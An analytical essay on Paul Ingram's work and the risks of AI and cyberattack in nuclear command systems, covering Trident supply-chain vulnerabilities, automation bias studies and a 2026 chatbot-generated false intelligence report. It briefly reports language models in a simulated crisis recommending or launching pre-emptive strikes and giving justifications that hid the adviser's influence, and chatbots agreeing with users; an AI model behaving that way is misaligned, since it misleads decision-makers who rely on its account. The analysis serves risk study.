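# Paul Ingram on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

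## Paul Ingram's work and how nuclear command systems operate

Paul Ingram is a British specialist in nuclear disarmament. From 2007 to 2019 he ran the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a think tank that works on nuclear deterrence and disarmament. He then became academic programme manager at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, and is now a research affiliate there. In 2017 he co-wrote a report on the computers aboard Britain's Trident missile submarines, including how far an air gap (physical separation from the internet and other networks) protects them. Little of his public work is about artificial intelligence.

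Most of his work concerns policy and diplomacy. In CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2022), a profile largely in his own words, he describes promoting nuclear disarmament as the main thread of his career. While at BASIC he set up and ran the Trident Commission of 2011 to 2014, in which senior politicians, former diplomats and a former chief of defence staff reviewed Britain's nuclear policy. Since 2019 he has worked with the Swedish Foreign Ministry on the Stepping Stones Approach, a programme of small, agreed steps towards nuclear disarmament. CSaP's *Paul Ingram*, a second Cambridge profile, says he has also taught systems thinking at the Open University and to senior civil servants. He studied politics and international relations, and neither profile mentions any training in computing. His judgement therefore carries more weight on how a government might respond to a bad or hurried warning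 than on how particular software behaves.

### One warning, from satellite to order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, means the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry and authenticate their orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites estimates of more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They all serve the president, who alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Much of the detail is secret and the primer relies on open documents, so it is a better guide to the order of events than to how the equipment works.

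The chain starts with early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect and assess a possible missile attack. Infrared sensors in orbit can detect the heat of a rocket motor, and the satellite relays the reading to command centres on the ground almost at once. At this stage the officers there have the location of a heat source but not yet a flight path.

Ground-based radar stations send out radio waves and track whatever reflects them, which shows where an object is going and roughly where it will come down. Software compares the sensor readings with preset thresholds and automatically raises an alert when a heat signature or trajectory exceeds them. In the United States, according to Saltini and colleagues, at least two independent kinds of sensor must detect the threat first. This rule guards against false alarms. Heat sensors and radars fail in different ways, so a fault or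 odd reflection that causes a false reading in one will probably not cause one in the other.

A warning network merges the raw feeds and produces a first description of the threat. Officers at centres such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon then review it with the help of a good deal of software. They can check it against other sources, such as radar aircraft, before taking it further.

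If they find the warning credible, they brief the president. Software sets out options that military planners prepared long before, with their likely consequences. It runs at US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. The president then has whatever remains of the decision time, the minutes between a credible warning and the last moment an order can take effect. For missiles in silos, that moment comes before the enemy warheads land, because an attacker knows where the silos are and may destroy them.

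Pre-programmed systems compose the order to fire only after a person has decided to give it. The order, called an emergency action message, is coded and carries its own authentication, because crews need proof that it is genuine before they will obey. Protected links then carry it to submarines, bombers and missile crews. These links also have to work after the first launch. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2024 that NC3 exists partly so that forces know when to stop.

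### What is different about Britain

Nuclear command systems differ widely between countries. Russia's resembles the American one in size and in having a single decision-maker, while Saltini and colleagues describe China's as simpler and free of Cold War hardware. In India and Pakistan, councils under the prime minister decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Britain carries its nuclear weapons on four submarines (Dorman, 2024, *The second failed Trident test*), and the Royal Navy claims to have kept up continuous patrols since the late 1960s. An attacker who cannot find the submarine on patrol cannot destroy it, so Britain can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is called a second-strike capability. The prime minister therefore does not need to fire while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. American submarines give a president the same assurance, but the United States, unlike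 Britain, also has missile silos that it could lose in an attack.

Each new British prime minister writes a letter instructing the submarine's commander whether to retaliate if an attack has wiped out the government. The letter would be pointless if the weapons had to be launched within minutes of a radar warning. Tony Blair turned white when the task fell to him in 1997, according to Sceptical Scot's *Labour’s long addiction to nuclear weapons* (2024), an opinion piece critical of the party's support for Trident.

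Outsiders have to infer much about the British chain of command because ministers will not describe it. When a peer asked in February 2025 about AI in British nuclear command systems, the defence minister Lord Coaker replied that only the prime minister can authorise use of the weapons, and he declined to give details (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). His colleague Luke Pollard went slightly further in March 2026, saying that ministers would maintain human political control "regardless of any potential application of artificial intelligence in our strategic systems" (Parallel Parliament, *Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Pollard's answer leaves the government free to use AI somewhere in those systems and does not disclose whether it already does.

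Ingram doubts that the submarines will stay hidden. In an essay for the website UnHerd, Ingram (2025) argued that autonomous drones, better sensors and networked interception could make Britain's next class of submarine, the Dreadnought, redundant before its first patrol, then about seven years away. If an adversary could track and sink the submarine in a crisis, he wrote, a prime minister might be tempted to launch first rather than lose the weapons. Britain would then share the problem of countries with vulnerable silos, and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first, would weaken. He cites no trial in which anyone has found a patrolling submarine this way, so the essay is a warning about where the technology may lead. The danger he describes would arise even if no navy put AI into its own command system.

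### Where software works now, and where machine learning could enter

Nuclear forces have used automation for decades, and most of it follows rules. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe rule-based missile warning software that identifies a launch and a trajectory, then passes the result to a human operator for validation. The same input always gives the same output. Nuclear planners have favoured such systems because engineers can predict and verify their behaviour.

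Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a launch detector this way, engineers would train it on many recorded signals until it learned to distinguish missiles from everything else. It might pick up patterns that nobody had thought to write down. But no one has recordings of a large missile attack, so the most important examples would have to come from tests and simulations.

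Machine learning is already entering peripheral parts of nuclear command systems. One of Mishra and Reiner's examples is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems. The table lists the main places where machine learning could be used next. Its last column comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a February 2025 workshop for 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks.

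| Task | What existing software does | What machine learning could add | Workshop participants' view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor analysis | Flags heat signatures and trajectories above a threshold | Separates warheads from decoys by learned patterns | Lower, for rule-based early warning |
| Fusion of intelligence | Matches satellite detections with radar tracks | Combines more sources, faster | Rises if generative AI is involved |
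| Decision support | Displays options and their consequences | Recommends a course of action within moments | Higher |
| Planning and targeting | Calculates trajectories from fixed flight profiles | Produces and re-ranks strike options as intelligence arrives | Higher |
| Maintenance | Reports the readiness of forces | Predicts which equipment will fail | Lower |

The participants' ranking depended on how much time pressure surrounds a task and whether a person can check the result. A wrong forecast about a pump wastes an engineer's afternoon, but if a president receives a wrong recommendation during an alert, there may not be enough time for anyone to find the mistake.

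Placing early warning in the lower-risk group makes sense for rule-based software that merges streams of data, which is what the participants had in mind. A learned detector would be riskier, because every later step relies on what the sensors report, and an error at the start could reach the president looking like an established fact. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that AI in early warning might give leaders more time or might produce false positives.

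Much of the American system is too old to run AI in daily operations, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and participants in its workshop knew of no agreed US guidance for judging proposals to add it. The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly, but by 2025, as Mishra and Reiner point out, Strategic Command was telling Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

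### Support for a decision and the decision itself

None of the uses in the table gives a machine the power to launch. Decision support tools sort information or propose options for a human, who decides. With delegated launch, software would issue the order based on its own interpretation of sensor data, without a person deciding at that moment. The American systems that Saltini and colleagues describe provide decision support, and act at machine speed only after a human has authorised the action.

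Governments usually express this as human control, a commitment that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Strategic Command promises a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. The word "informing" extends this promise beyond the final order to warning and analysis. The statement does not specify how much information the human must see or how much time they must have to check it.

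Leaders have good reasons of their own to keep the launch decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would soon lose the power to do it, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to hand over consequential decisions. In China, launch authority belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. The argument is persuasive about the order to fire. The essay's further claim, that armed forces are not spending money to bring AI into nuclear decisions, is true only if "decisions" is read narrowly, given what Strategic Command told Congress.

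A human decision can still be a bad one. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could raise the risk by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information during a crisis. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, could have a similar effect. In each case a person gives the order, so a ban on delegated launch would not remove the danger. The argument therefore has to be about the quality of the information leaders receive and the time they have to question it.

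### What Ingram has said about AI

Very little of Ingram's public record deals with AI directly. The 2017 Trident report was about cyberattack. His 2022 profile makes one passing reference to "emerging technologies" and does not mention AI. An undated interview with the podcast The Voices of War, recorded while he was CSER's programme manager, covered command systems and their safeguards, but the published list of topics does not include AI.

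Ingram came closer to the subject in May 2023, on a panel with Rear Admiral John Gower and the Chatham House researcher Patricia Lewis. In his opening remarks, he said that emerging disruptive technologies were making control of nuclear weapons less certain every month, but he did not single out AI or explain how the uncertainty would grow.

Since then he has written mostly about deterrence and the effects of nuclear war. The European Leadership Network's author page, *Paul Ingram*, lists two commentaries from 2024, one in May with Ward Wilson on the adverse effects of deterrence and one in June with Adam Thomson on how societies would react to a nuclear catastrophe. The UnHerd essay, published in June 2025, deals with autonomous drones and sensors and never uses the term AI. That August he told The i Paper that the risk of nuclear conflict had increased significantly in the preceding few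 years and was "massively higher than should be tolerable". Salisbury CND reposted that quote in *Paul Ingram* (2025).

Only one item is explicitly about AI. According to an undated, one-sentence notice from CSER, Ingram spoke to the Daily Express US about the danger of AI and nuclear weapons systems. The notice includes none of his reasoning. His most detailed work on software in nuclear forces is older and concerns the computers on Britain's submarines.

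## 2016 to 2019: the warning about Trident's computers

The dispute over Trident's computers began before Ingram wrote about it. In 2015 Des Browne, who had been defence secretary from 2006 to 2008, warned that hackers might make Britain's nuclear weapons obsolete. He drew on personal experience and on a 2013 cyberattack report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. According to Futter (2016), in *Is Trident safe from cyber attack?*, some people responded that the system was inherently safe because an air gap separates submarines on patrol from the internet, while others expected cyberattacks to defeat it before work on its successor had begun.

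Ministers relied on the air gap. In December 2015 Lord West, a former head of the navy, told the House of Lords that the whole firing chain had certainly been air-gapped until 2006, and asked whether it would stay that way after future upgrades. Hansard's *Cyberattack* (2015) records that the minister promised to write to him. According to Parallel Parliament's *Trident Submarines* (2016), the defence minister Philip Dunne said in March 2016 that the American report had not alerted the ministry to anything new.

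### The 2016 primer and an insider's reply

Parliament voted in July 2016 to replace the submarines. That year BASIC produced five briefings for MPs on Trident, and Ingram co-wrote the one on cyberattack with BASIC researcher Aleem Datoo, its lead author. *A Primer on Trident’s Cyber Vulnerabilities* (BASIC, 2016) asks in its summary what would be left of nuclear deterrence if an adversary had some confidence of preventing a launch. It warns that Trident could become a "destabilising liability".

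Datoo (2017) set out the same case in a newsletter article for the group Scientists for Global Responsibility. Malicious software can enter Trident's systems during construction, overhaul or maintenance and lie dormant until something activates it. Trident is most exposed when technicians update its software and hardware, and much of the work on its components takes place abroad or inside private companies. Datoo also described a worm that got into Windows computers in the Royal Navy and the House of Commons in 2008. That incident is evidence that malicious software can infect naval networks, but not that it can infect a missile.

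BASIC also published a reply from the former official responsible for the annual report on the British deterrent's vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2014. In BASIC's *Concerning SSBN Vulnerability* (an SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine armed with ballistic missiles), the official objected that the primer used the word "Trident" too loosely. The submarine's command system, which handles tactical information and torpedoes, was moving to a version of Windows. But the official said that this system had no link to the missiles, the warheads or the equipment that controls them, so there was "simply no cyber pathway" for an attacker to cause an unauthorised launch or block an authorised one. The official conceded that computers for design, purchasing and logistics have potential weaknesses, as they do in any government department or company.

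This is the best-informed objection on the public record, and it refutes any argument that infers a danger to the warheads directly from the use of Windows. It is less relevant to how software gets into the missiles.

### From the air gap to the supply chain

*Hacking UK Trident* (Abaimov and Ingram, 2017) examined that problem at length. Stanislav Abaimov was a doctoral researcher in cyber security at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, and much of the technical detail is presumably his. He and Ingram used only public information and wrote that their conclusions could not be final. They thought a serious attack would need a sustained and expensive effort, almost certainly by a state with good spies, and dismissed the idea that a teenager in a basement could start a nuclear war.

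They accepted much of what officials had said. A submarine on patrol has no internet connection and transmits only in an extreme emergency. The very low frequency radio that reaches it underwater carries about 300 bits a second, or roughly 450 words a minute, which they agreed is too slow to deliver malicious software. They also accepted that the missile controls are separate from the systems that run the submarine. But they rejected the argument that an air gap at sea means nobody can hack Trident, calling it "patently false, and complacent".

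British missile submarines spend only about 30 to 45 per cent of their time at sea. The rest of the time, engineers may be repairing, refitting or updating them, and updates bring new code aboard. Hundreds of companies make the submarines' parts and write their software, and the authors assumed that many of them have weak security. An intruder who got into one of those companies could tamper with its products without going near a submarine. The authors' main precedent was Stuxnet, the program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Natanz also had an air gap, and by their account unsuspecting contractors carried the program across it.

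Britain also depends on American contractors, who build and maintain the missiles it draws from a pool shared with the US Navy at Kings Bay, Georgia. Security there is an American responsibility, so even a very strict British inspection regime would cover only part of the system. This answers the former official, though the report does not present it as a reply. Keeping the missile controls apart from the submarine's other computers protects them from an infection on board, but not from a fault that arrived with the missile.

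Code introduced this way could stay inactive until a particular event, such as an order to launch. Ordinary checks might never trigger it, so the navy could run a compromised submarine for years and find out only in a war. Long building times add to the difficulty. Work on the first Dreadnought hull started in autumn 2016 for patrols in the early 2030s, and the authors expected its technology to be several generations old by then. The Vanguard submarines they examined are older, and all four were still in service in January 2026, according to Hansard's *Royal Navy* (2026).

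The report lists possible targets ranging from navigation and life support to the reactor and the missiles. It calls an unauthorised launch the worst case and "highly unlikely". To fire, an officer pulls a mechanical trigger modelled on a Colt revolver, and software cannot imitate the pull. The report rates attacks on the reactor, the missile controls or the submarine's ability to hide as more likely.

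### How doubt could do harm without an attack

Second-strike capability deters only if other governments believe in it. Abaimov and Ingram argued that the possibility of a successful cyberattack could weaken that belief, and with it strategic stability, even if no one ever carried out an attack.

One problem is that a cyberattack can leave one side knowing something the other does not. The authors gave the example of Israel's reported sabotage of Syrian air defences before it bombed a reactor there in 2007. In a nuclear crisis, a leader who believed his hackers had disabled Britain's missiles might push too far against a prime minister who believed they worked.

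Doubt could also affect the side that owns the weapons. The authors acknowledged that commanders who mistrust their instruments may hesitate to fire, which would improve safety. But they thought commanders were more likely to feel pressure to fire early, while they still controlled their systems.

They offered no evidence for that ranking, and it seems to depend on what kind of sabotage the commander fears. If systems are failing one after another, waiting leaves fewer of them working. But hidden code that activates on launch would ruin an early launch as surely as a late one, so fearing it is no reason to hurry. Britain's submarines can also wait safely while they stay hidden. The overconfident adversary is the more convincing danger, because it requires only a mistaken belief that Trident has a weakness.

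Defending against attacks can make the doubt worse. To find out how attackers plan to get in, defenders have to break into the attackers' networks, and the other side may well think they are preparing sabotage. Abaimov and Ingram described a dilemma in which rivals break into each other's nuclear systems partly to protect their own.

### Recommendations and cost

Above all, they recommended giving cyber protection the highest priority at every stage of the Dreadnought programme and throughout its supply chain. They wanted specialists, some of them on board, to monitor the submarines' systems day and night. They also called for regular updates, inspections, simulation exercises and tests in which friendly hackers try to break in, though they admitted that these activities can introduce threats.

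Since no defence would be complete, the authors suggested that planners borrow a practice from civilian security by assuming that an intruder is already inside and preparing back-ups, recovery procedures and contingency plans. They also suggested that governments weigh the threat when choosing which weapons to buy. This point fits Ingram's wider case for disarmament, but a supporter of Trident could accept it too.

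The report contains no cost estimate, saying only that protection would have major implications for the budget, "with uncertain success". Forces News' *Britain's Trident Subs Vulnerable To Catastrophic Cyberattacks* attributes a figure of several billion pounds over 15 years to the authors, but gives no breakdown. Datoo had earlier cited a Defense Science Board estimate of $500 million a year for the United States.

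### Official and expert reactions

The report came out just after WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom, had disrupted hospitals across Britain in May 2017. Many of the victims ran old versions of Windows. Michael Fallon, then defence secretary, would not tell the BBC whether the submarines did too, but The Independent reported his assurance that they were safe and operated "in isolation" on patrol. A government spokesperson gave much the same answer in IBTimes UK's *Are Britain's nuclear weapons systems 'vulnerable' to mass cyberattacks?*. In July, according to Parallel Parliament's *Trident* (2017), Fallon told an MP that the ministry continually assessed the fleet's resilience and that he was withholding information about specific systems.

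These answers leave most of the report's argument unaddressed, because they are about submarines on patrol and the argument is mostly about what happens before a patrol begins. They are also weak evidence of safety. A minister would say the same thing if the system were unsafe, because admitting a weakness would damage the confidence on which deterrence depends.

Browne endorsed the report on its back page, writing that it was "irresponsibly complacent" to imagine such systems were immune. He was not a lifelong opponent of Trident, having steered the original decision to renew it through Parliament in 2007. But he had left the ministry nearly nine years before the report, and his statement includes no new technical evidence.

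UK Defence Journal, a news site, objected to comparisons with the hospitals, pointing out that the Windows-based command system does not control Trident and has no internet connection. In the same article, it accepted that the greatest threat comes in port, during software updates. It also reported that the United States and Britain planned to upgrade the missiles' software against cyberattack, and quoted a US Navy spokesman who called such threats "a legitimate concern". The planned upgrades are more informative than the ministers' assurances, since they suggest that both governments took a threat to the missiles themselves seriously enough to spend money on it.

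Andrew Futter, a nuclear strategy specialist at Leicester University, saw only a "very, very slim" threat that a hacker could take control, according to The Week's *Trident software to be revised over hacking fears*. He had also written that because Trident depends on complex software, one must assume it is vulnerable to interference in some way. These judgements are compatible because disrupting a launch is easier than taking control of one.

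### Possible, but how likely?

Abaimov and Ingram made a sound case that an attack is possible. Trident depends on a lot of software from many suppliers, and attackers have crossed air gaps elsewhere. BASIC's earlier comment, *The impact of cyber vulnerability*, had referred to a "high probability" that malicious code would prevent a launch at a critical moment. The 2017 report does not estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and public evidence could not have supported such an estimate.

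The report discusses, for example, a failed test in June 2016, when HMS Vengeance fired a Trident missile off Florida and controllers reportedly had to destroy it after its data showed anomalies. The authors wrote that malicious software could have caused the failure, but so could ageing parts or new parts that had been tested too little. They found no strong evidence either way. An ordinary fault would have looked the same from outside, so the failure should not much change anyone's estimate of the risk of a cyberattack. The report also uses the claims of a submariner who said publicly in 2015 that he often boarded without a bag check, though the authors caution that his account may not be true.

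Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* rates the likelihood of attempted cyberattacks on nuclear weapons systems as relatively high. How many would succeed depends on defences that outsiders cannot inspect. The former official wrote that an open debate about those defences "will not happen", because the research is rightly classified. This secrecy may be good security policy, but it leaves the public unable to check either the warning or the reassurance.

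A more recent case is a small test of the supply-chain argument. A subcontractor outsourced work on an intranet page for Rolls-Royce Submarines, apparently to developers in Belarus, a close ally of Russia. The page was separate from the company's classified systems. The defence minister Maria Eagle said, in an answer posted by the MP Julian Lewis, that investigators had found no evidence of Belarusian nationals gaining access to sensitive information. The work had spread to an unexpected place, much as Abaimov and Ingram feared, but the separation that officials relied on seems to have worked.

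### What carries over to machine learning

*Hacking UK Trident* never mentions AI or machine learning. It uses "autonomous" to describe malicious code that acts without further instructions and robotic vehicles such as underwater drones. Parts of its reasoning apply to machine-learning software in nuclear forces, but the paper does not make the comparison that follows.

The supply-chain argument also applies to AI, and is probably stronger there. Developers often start from a model that another organisation has trained on more data than anyone could read. A navy that bought such a system would have to trust the sources of the data as well as the people who wrote the code. Updates are again a problem, because retraining a model can alter its behaviour in cases that nobody meant to change, whereas a conventional patch changes particular lines of a program. Engineers would need to repeat their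 tests after each retraining.

A model that passes every test and then fails on a rare input is also similar to dormant code. Inspectors can search an ordinary program for a malicious instruction, but a neural network's behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical settings, so there may be no single place to look. Leaders who knew this might distrust a correct warning, and an adversary who thought the model could not detect something might take more risks.

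Other parts of the report do not apply to machine learning. Abaimov and Ingram were writing about attackers, and took some comfort from how few could manage an attack. A machine-learning model can be wrong even when nobody has interfered with it. An air gap would not prevent that kind of error, and a clean back-up would contain the same fault. The mechanical trigger would not help if a bad assessment had led the prime minister to give a genuine order. Machine learning is also most likely to be used in warning and decision support on land, where systems must constantly take in outside data and cannot be isolated as a submarine can.

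## Since 2021: decision time, trust in computers and false alarms

Ingram's later remarks on technology are brief and are more about people than machines. At the 2023 panel with Gower and Lewis, the chair asked him how emerging technologies and climate change affect nuclear risk. He spent most of his answer on how crises combine. Mass migration, for example, could push populist governments towards extreme measures, and a leader with nuclear weapons might be tempted to use them. He said he had to listen to people unlike himself, including Iranians, Russians and North Koreans, and to doubt his own grasp of events "because increasingly we know less".

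In context, that remark is a plea for humility towards adversaries. Ingram did not explain what a computer would do wrong, either there or in his opening claim that control of nuclear weapons was becoming less certain. He was more specific about leaders' ignorance of consequences. He wanted anyone who might release nuclear weapons to know what happens when they "light the match in the room full of gasoline", and doubted that they did.

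In August 2025 Ingram told The i Paper that the threat of nuclear war had probably grown in the previous couple of months. The article was about regional conflicts that might spread, and his warning was not about AI either. CSER's notice of his Daily Express US interview omits his reasoning, so the explanations of how AI could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous have to come from other people, including the two who shared the stage with him.

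### Decision time

Gower spent six years briefing British prime ministers, foreign secretaries and defence secretaries on nuclear weapons. He told the audience that one of them fell asleep 20 minutes into an hour-long briefing. He thought the risk in 2023 was higher than at any time in his life, partly because leaders in a crisis would face cluttered and faked information.

He supported this with a project at the Council on Strategic Risks, the Washington organisation he advises. Participants replayed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis with 24-hour news, Twitter, deepfakes, cyber warfare and early AI added, and concluded that nuclear war would have come within about 36 hours. The real crisis lasted 13 days, and Gower credited its peaceful end to tight control of information and discussion among very few people.

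The exercise added five things at once, so it cannot show how much AI contributed. Lewis agreed with much of what Gower said but thought that 1962 had also been extremely dangerous, and that people who survive a crisis tend to remember it as less bad than it was. If she is right, the replay began from a situation already close to war, and modern technology accounts for less of the result.

A missile warning leaves a leader only minutes to decide what to do. In an invented example, a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 10 minutes to confirm the warning, the briefing takes five, and an order needs five to take effect. That leaves the leader 10 minutes to decide. If AI halves the time for confirmation, the leader has 15.

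Now suppose the adversary deploys a missile that arrives in 20 minutes. AI would give the leader five minutes to decide instead of none, but that is still less time than the leader had before either side modernised.

Habits can also use up the saved minutes. Slovic and Lin mention a Pentagon review meant to give the president "more options" for using nuclear weapons in a crisis, and a longer list takes longer to read. Staff who know that the assessment now takes five minutes may expect a quicker answer. Whether the leader gets the extra time depends on the procedures a government adopts, and a government with faster software could equally set an earlier deadline.

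### Trust in computers

In September 1983 a Soviet early warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, used knowledge that did not come from the satellites to decide that it was a false alarm. According to Messmer, two of his reasons were that five missiles seemed far too few for an American attack and that he knew the system was new and relatively untested. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* explains that a small strike would have done little damage to Soviet nuclear forces and would have invited retaliation.

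Lewis told this story on the panel and asked whether anyone in North Korea or Putin's Russia would now do the same. Gower doubted that anyone anywhere would. He said that he and Petrov grew up without computers and learned to distrust the early ones because they were so bad, whereas people raised on phones and video games trust the machine first. Lewis thought people were smarter than that. She worried more about whether a junior officer would feel able to challenge authority when doing so might be fatal.

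Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, summarises an undergraduate thesis that put 113 people in roughly Petrov's position. Participants read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One group worked alone. The others also saw a risk assessment, manipulated by Tao, that they believed came from a language model trained on military data.

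After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Some had an adviser that performed reliably throughout, while others saw it fail once, when it rated a plainly low-risk situation as very dangerous. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the adviser put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

Of the participants whose adviser had been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no adviser and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the adviser fail. The adviser used the same 25 indicators as the participants, so it had no secret intelligence that might have justified deferring to it.

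The groups were small, and these percentages represent roughly a dozen people in the first group and three or four in each of the others. Most participants had no relevant expertise. Tao had no group with a human adviser, so the result may show deference to any confident adviser with a good record. Real operators might trust a system more after years of good service than these people did after four rounds, but they might also think harder when the missiles are real.

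Tao did not compare age groups, so the experiment cannot settle the argument between Gower and Lewis. But one visible failure brought launches back to the level of the group without an adviser. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have been brought up to trust computers so deeply that nobody could repeat Petrov's decision. The experiment did not test Lewis's own worry, because no participant had a commander to defy.

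Chatbots may create a further problem because they tend to agree with their users. In a Princeton paper described by Defense One (2026), a popular chatbot's ordinary replies made people more confident but "no closer to the truth". An officer who already suspects an attack, and whose question reflects that suspicion, could mistake the chatbot's agreement for a second opinion.

Tao ran the same crises on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With no adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With a reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched nine times in ten and GPT-4 four times in ten. These results are much weaker evidence about human officers, because ten runs of one model are repeated draws from the same system, unlike ten people with different training and temperaments. Tao also did not test different instructions, which might have changed the outcome, and both models are now years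 out of date.

Such tests are more useful for checking software that might advise a human. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its stated reasons left out the adviser and described the indicators as high-risk. An officer who asked a system like that to justify its recommendation could get a misleading answer. AI Frontiers reports scores of research projects on AI's readiness to start a nuclear war, backed by millions of dollars in grants. But more model tests would not make up for the shortage of experiments on trained officers.

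### A Chinese cargo ship, spring 2026

The nearest real case comes from conventional operations. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how a report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and the chatbot drew on classified and public material and reached a false conclusion. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command.

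Commanders treated it as they would any other report. Aircraft were airborne and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the document more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and stopped the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

The word "nuclear" in this story refers only to the supposed cargo. None of the published accounts mentions nuclear forces, a change in alert level or an early warning system. The details come from four unnamed people who spoke to CNN, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and argues that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force and the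 fighting to escalate to nuclear weapons, but the boarding did not go ahead.

It is still good evidence of automation bias outside a laboratory. The formatting probably made matters worse, because it made a chatbot's guess look like an analyst's work to commanders. CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred before and that the armed forces had no common rules for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. People caught this error because they had time for a second look, but after a missile warning they might have only a few minutes.

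The case also gives Gower some anecdotal support. *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel* (Torres, 2026), a second-hand summary, reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts tend to rely on chatbots uncritically. Nobody appears to have measured whether older analysts do better.

### Why most alarms can be false

A very accurate warning system can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because attacks are so rare. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a one-in-10,000 chance of raising an alarm anyway. These numbers are invented. Over a million days, one would expect about one attack and 100 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

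$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.0001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.0098$$

or about 1 per cent. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would hardly change this.

Even if machine learning cut false alarms tenfold, there would still be about 10 of them over the same million days, and only about 9 per cent of all alarms would be real.

The old system gave a false alarm about once every 27 years, and the new one gives one about once every 270. Most officers on duty would serve a full career without seeing the new system fail. Like Tao's participants with the reliable adviser, they could come to trust it nearly completely, even though an alarm would still be more likely to be false than real.

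The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a severe crisis had raised the chance of attack that day to one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system would be real about 91 per cent of the time. This assumes that the false alarm rate stays the same in a crisis, but it might not, because forces are moving and analysts are looking harder for signs of attack. An officer who overestimates the chance of attack will also overestimate the chance that the alarm is real.

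Adding a second, independent kind of sensor makes alarms far more reliable than modestly improving the first. If both have the error rates of the original system and both must detect an attack before anyone raises an alarm, they will give a false reading on the same day only once in 100 million days. An alarm on an otherwise ordinary day would then be real about 99 per cent of the time.

The American rule that two kinds of sensor must agree is based on this logic, which depends on the sensors' errors being unrelated. A single machine-learning model interpreting both feeds could misread them in the same way. Tao recommends that AI systems assessing the same danger run separately, be trained on different data, and not use each other's output as input.

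### AI as a safeguard

AI could also help an officer identify a false alarm. Software could compare a signal with past sensor faults and point out what does not fit, such as an attack too small to make military sense. Messmer suggests that AI could give leaders more time to de-escalate. It might also produce a clearer briefing than a tired official could at short notice, and Gower's example of the sleeping minister suggests that people do not always perform well.

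Brookings says it is "anyone's guess" whether an AI system would have reached Petrov's conclusion, because prevailing doctrine held that any incoming attack probably required immediate retaliation. A modern language model could certainly produce his argument about the five missiles, because so many people have written about it. A false alarm unlike the one in 1983 would be a harder test.

A tool used only to find reasons to doubt a warning would be safer than one that also recommends a response, though it might sometimes treat a real attack as a false alarm. That mistake would be less dangerous for Britain, whose submarines are hidden, than for a country that relies on silos.

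Slovic and Lin argue that even accurate information will not be enough. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official wonders whether they are preparing for something. The danger comes from how the official interprets the movement. They also describe a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a hypothetical ground war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States could win the war on the ground, but a nuclear strike on a large city would end it sooner and spare American troops.

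The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent of those who read that it would kill two million. Slovic and Lin attribute the small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, only 5.1 per cent chose the deadlier one, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

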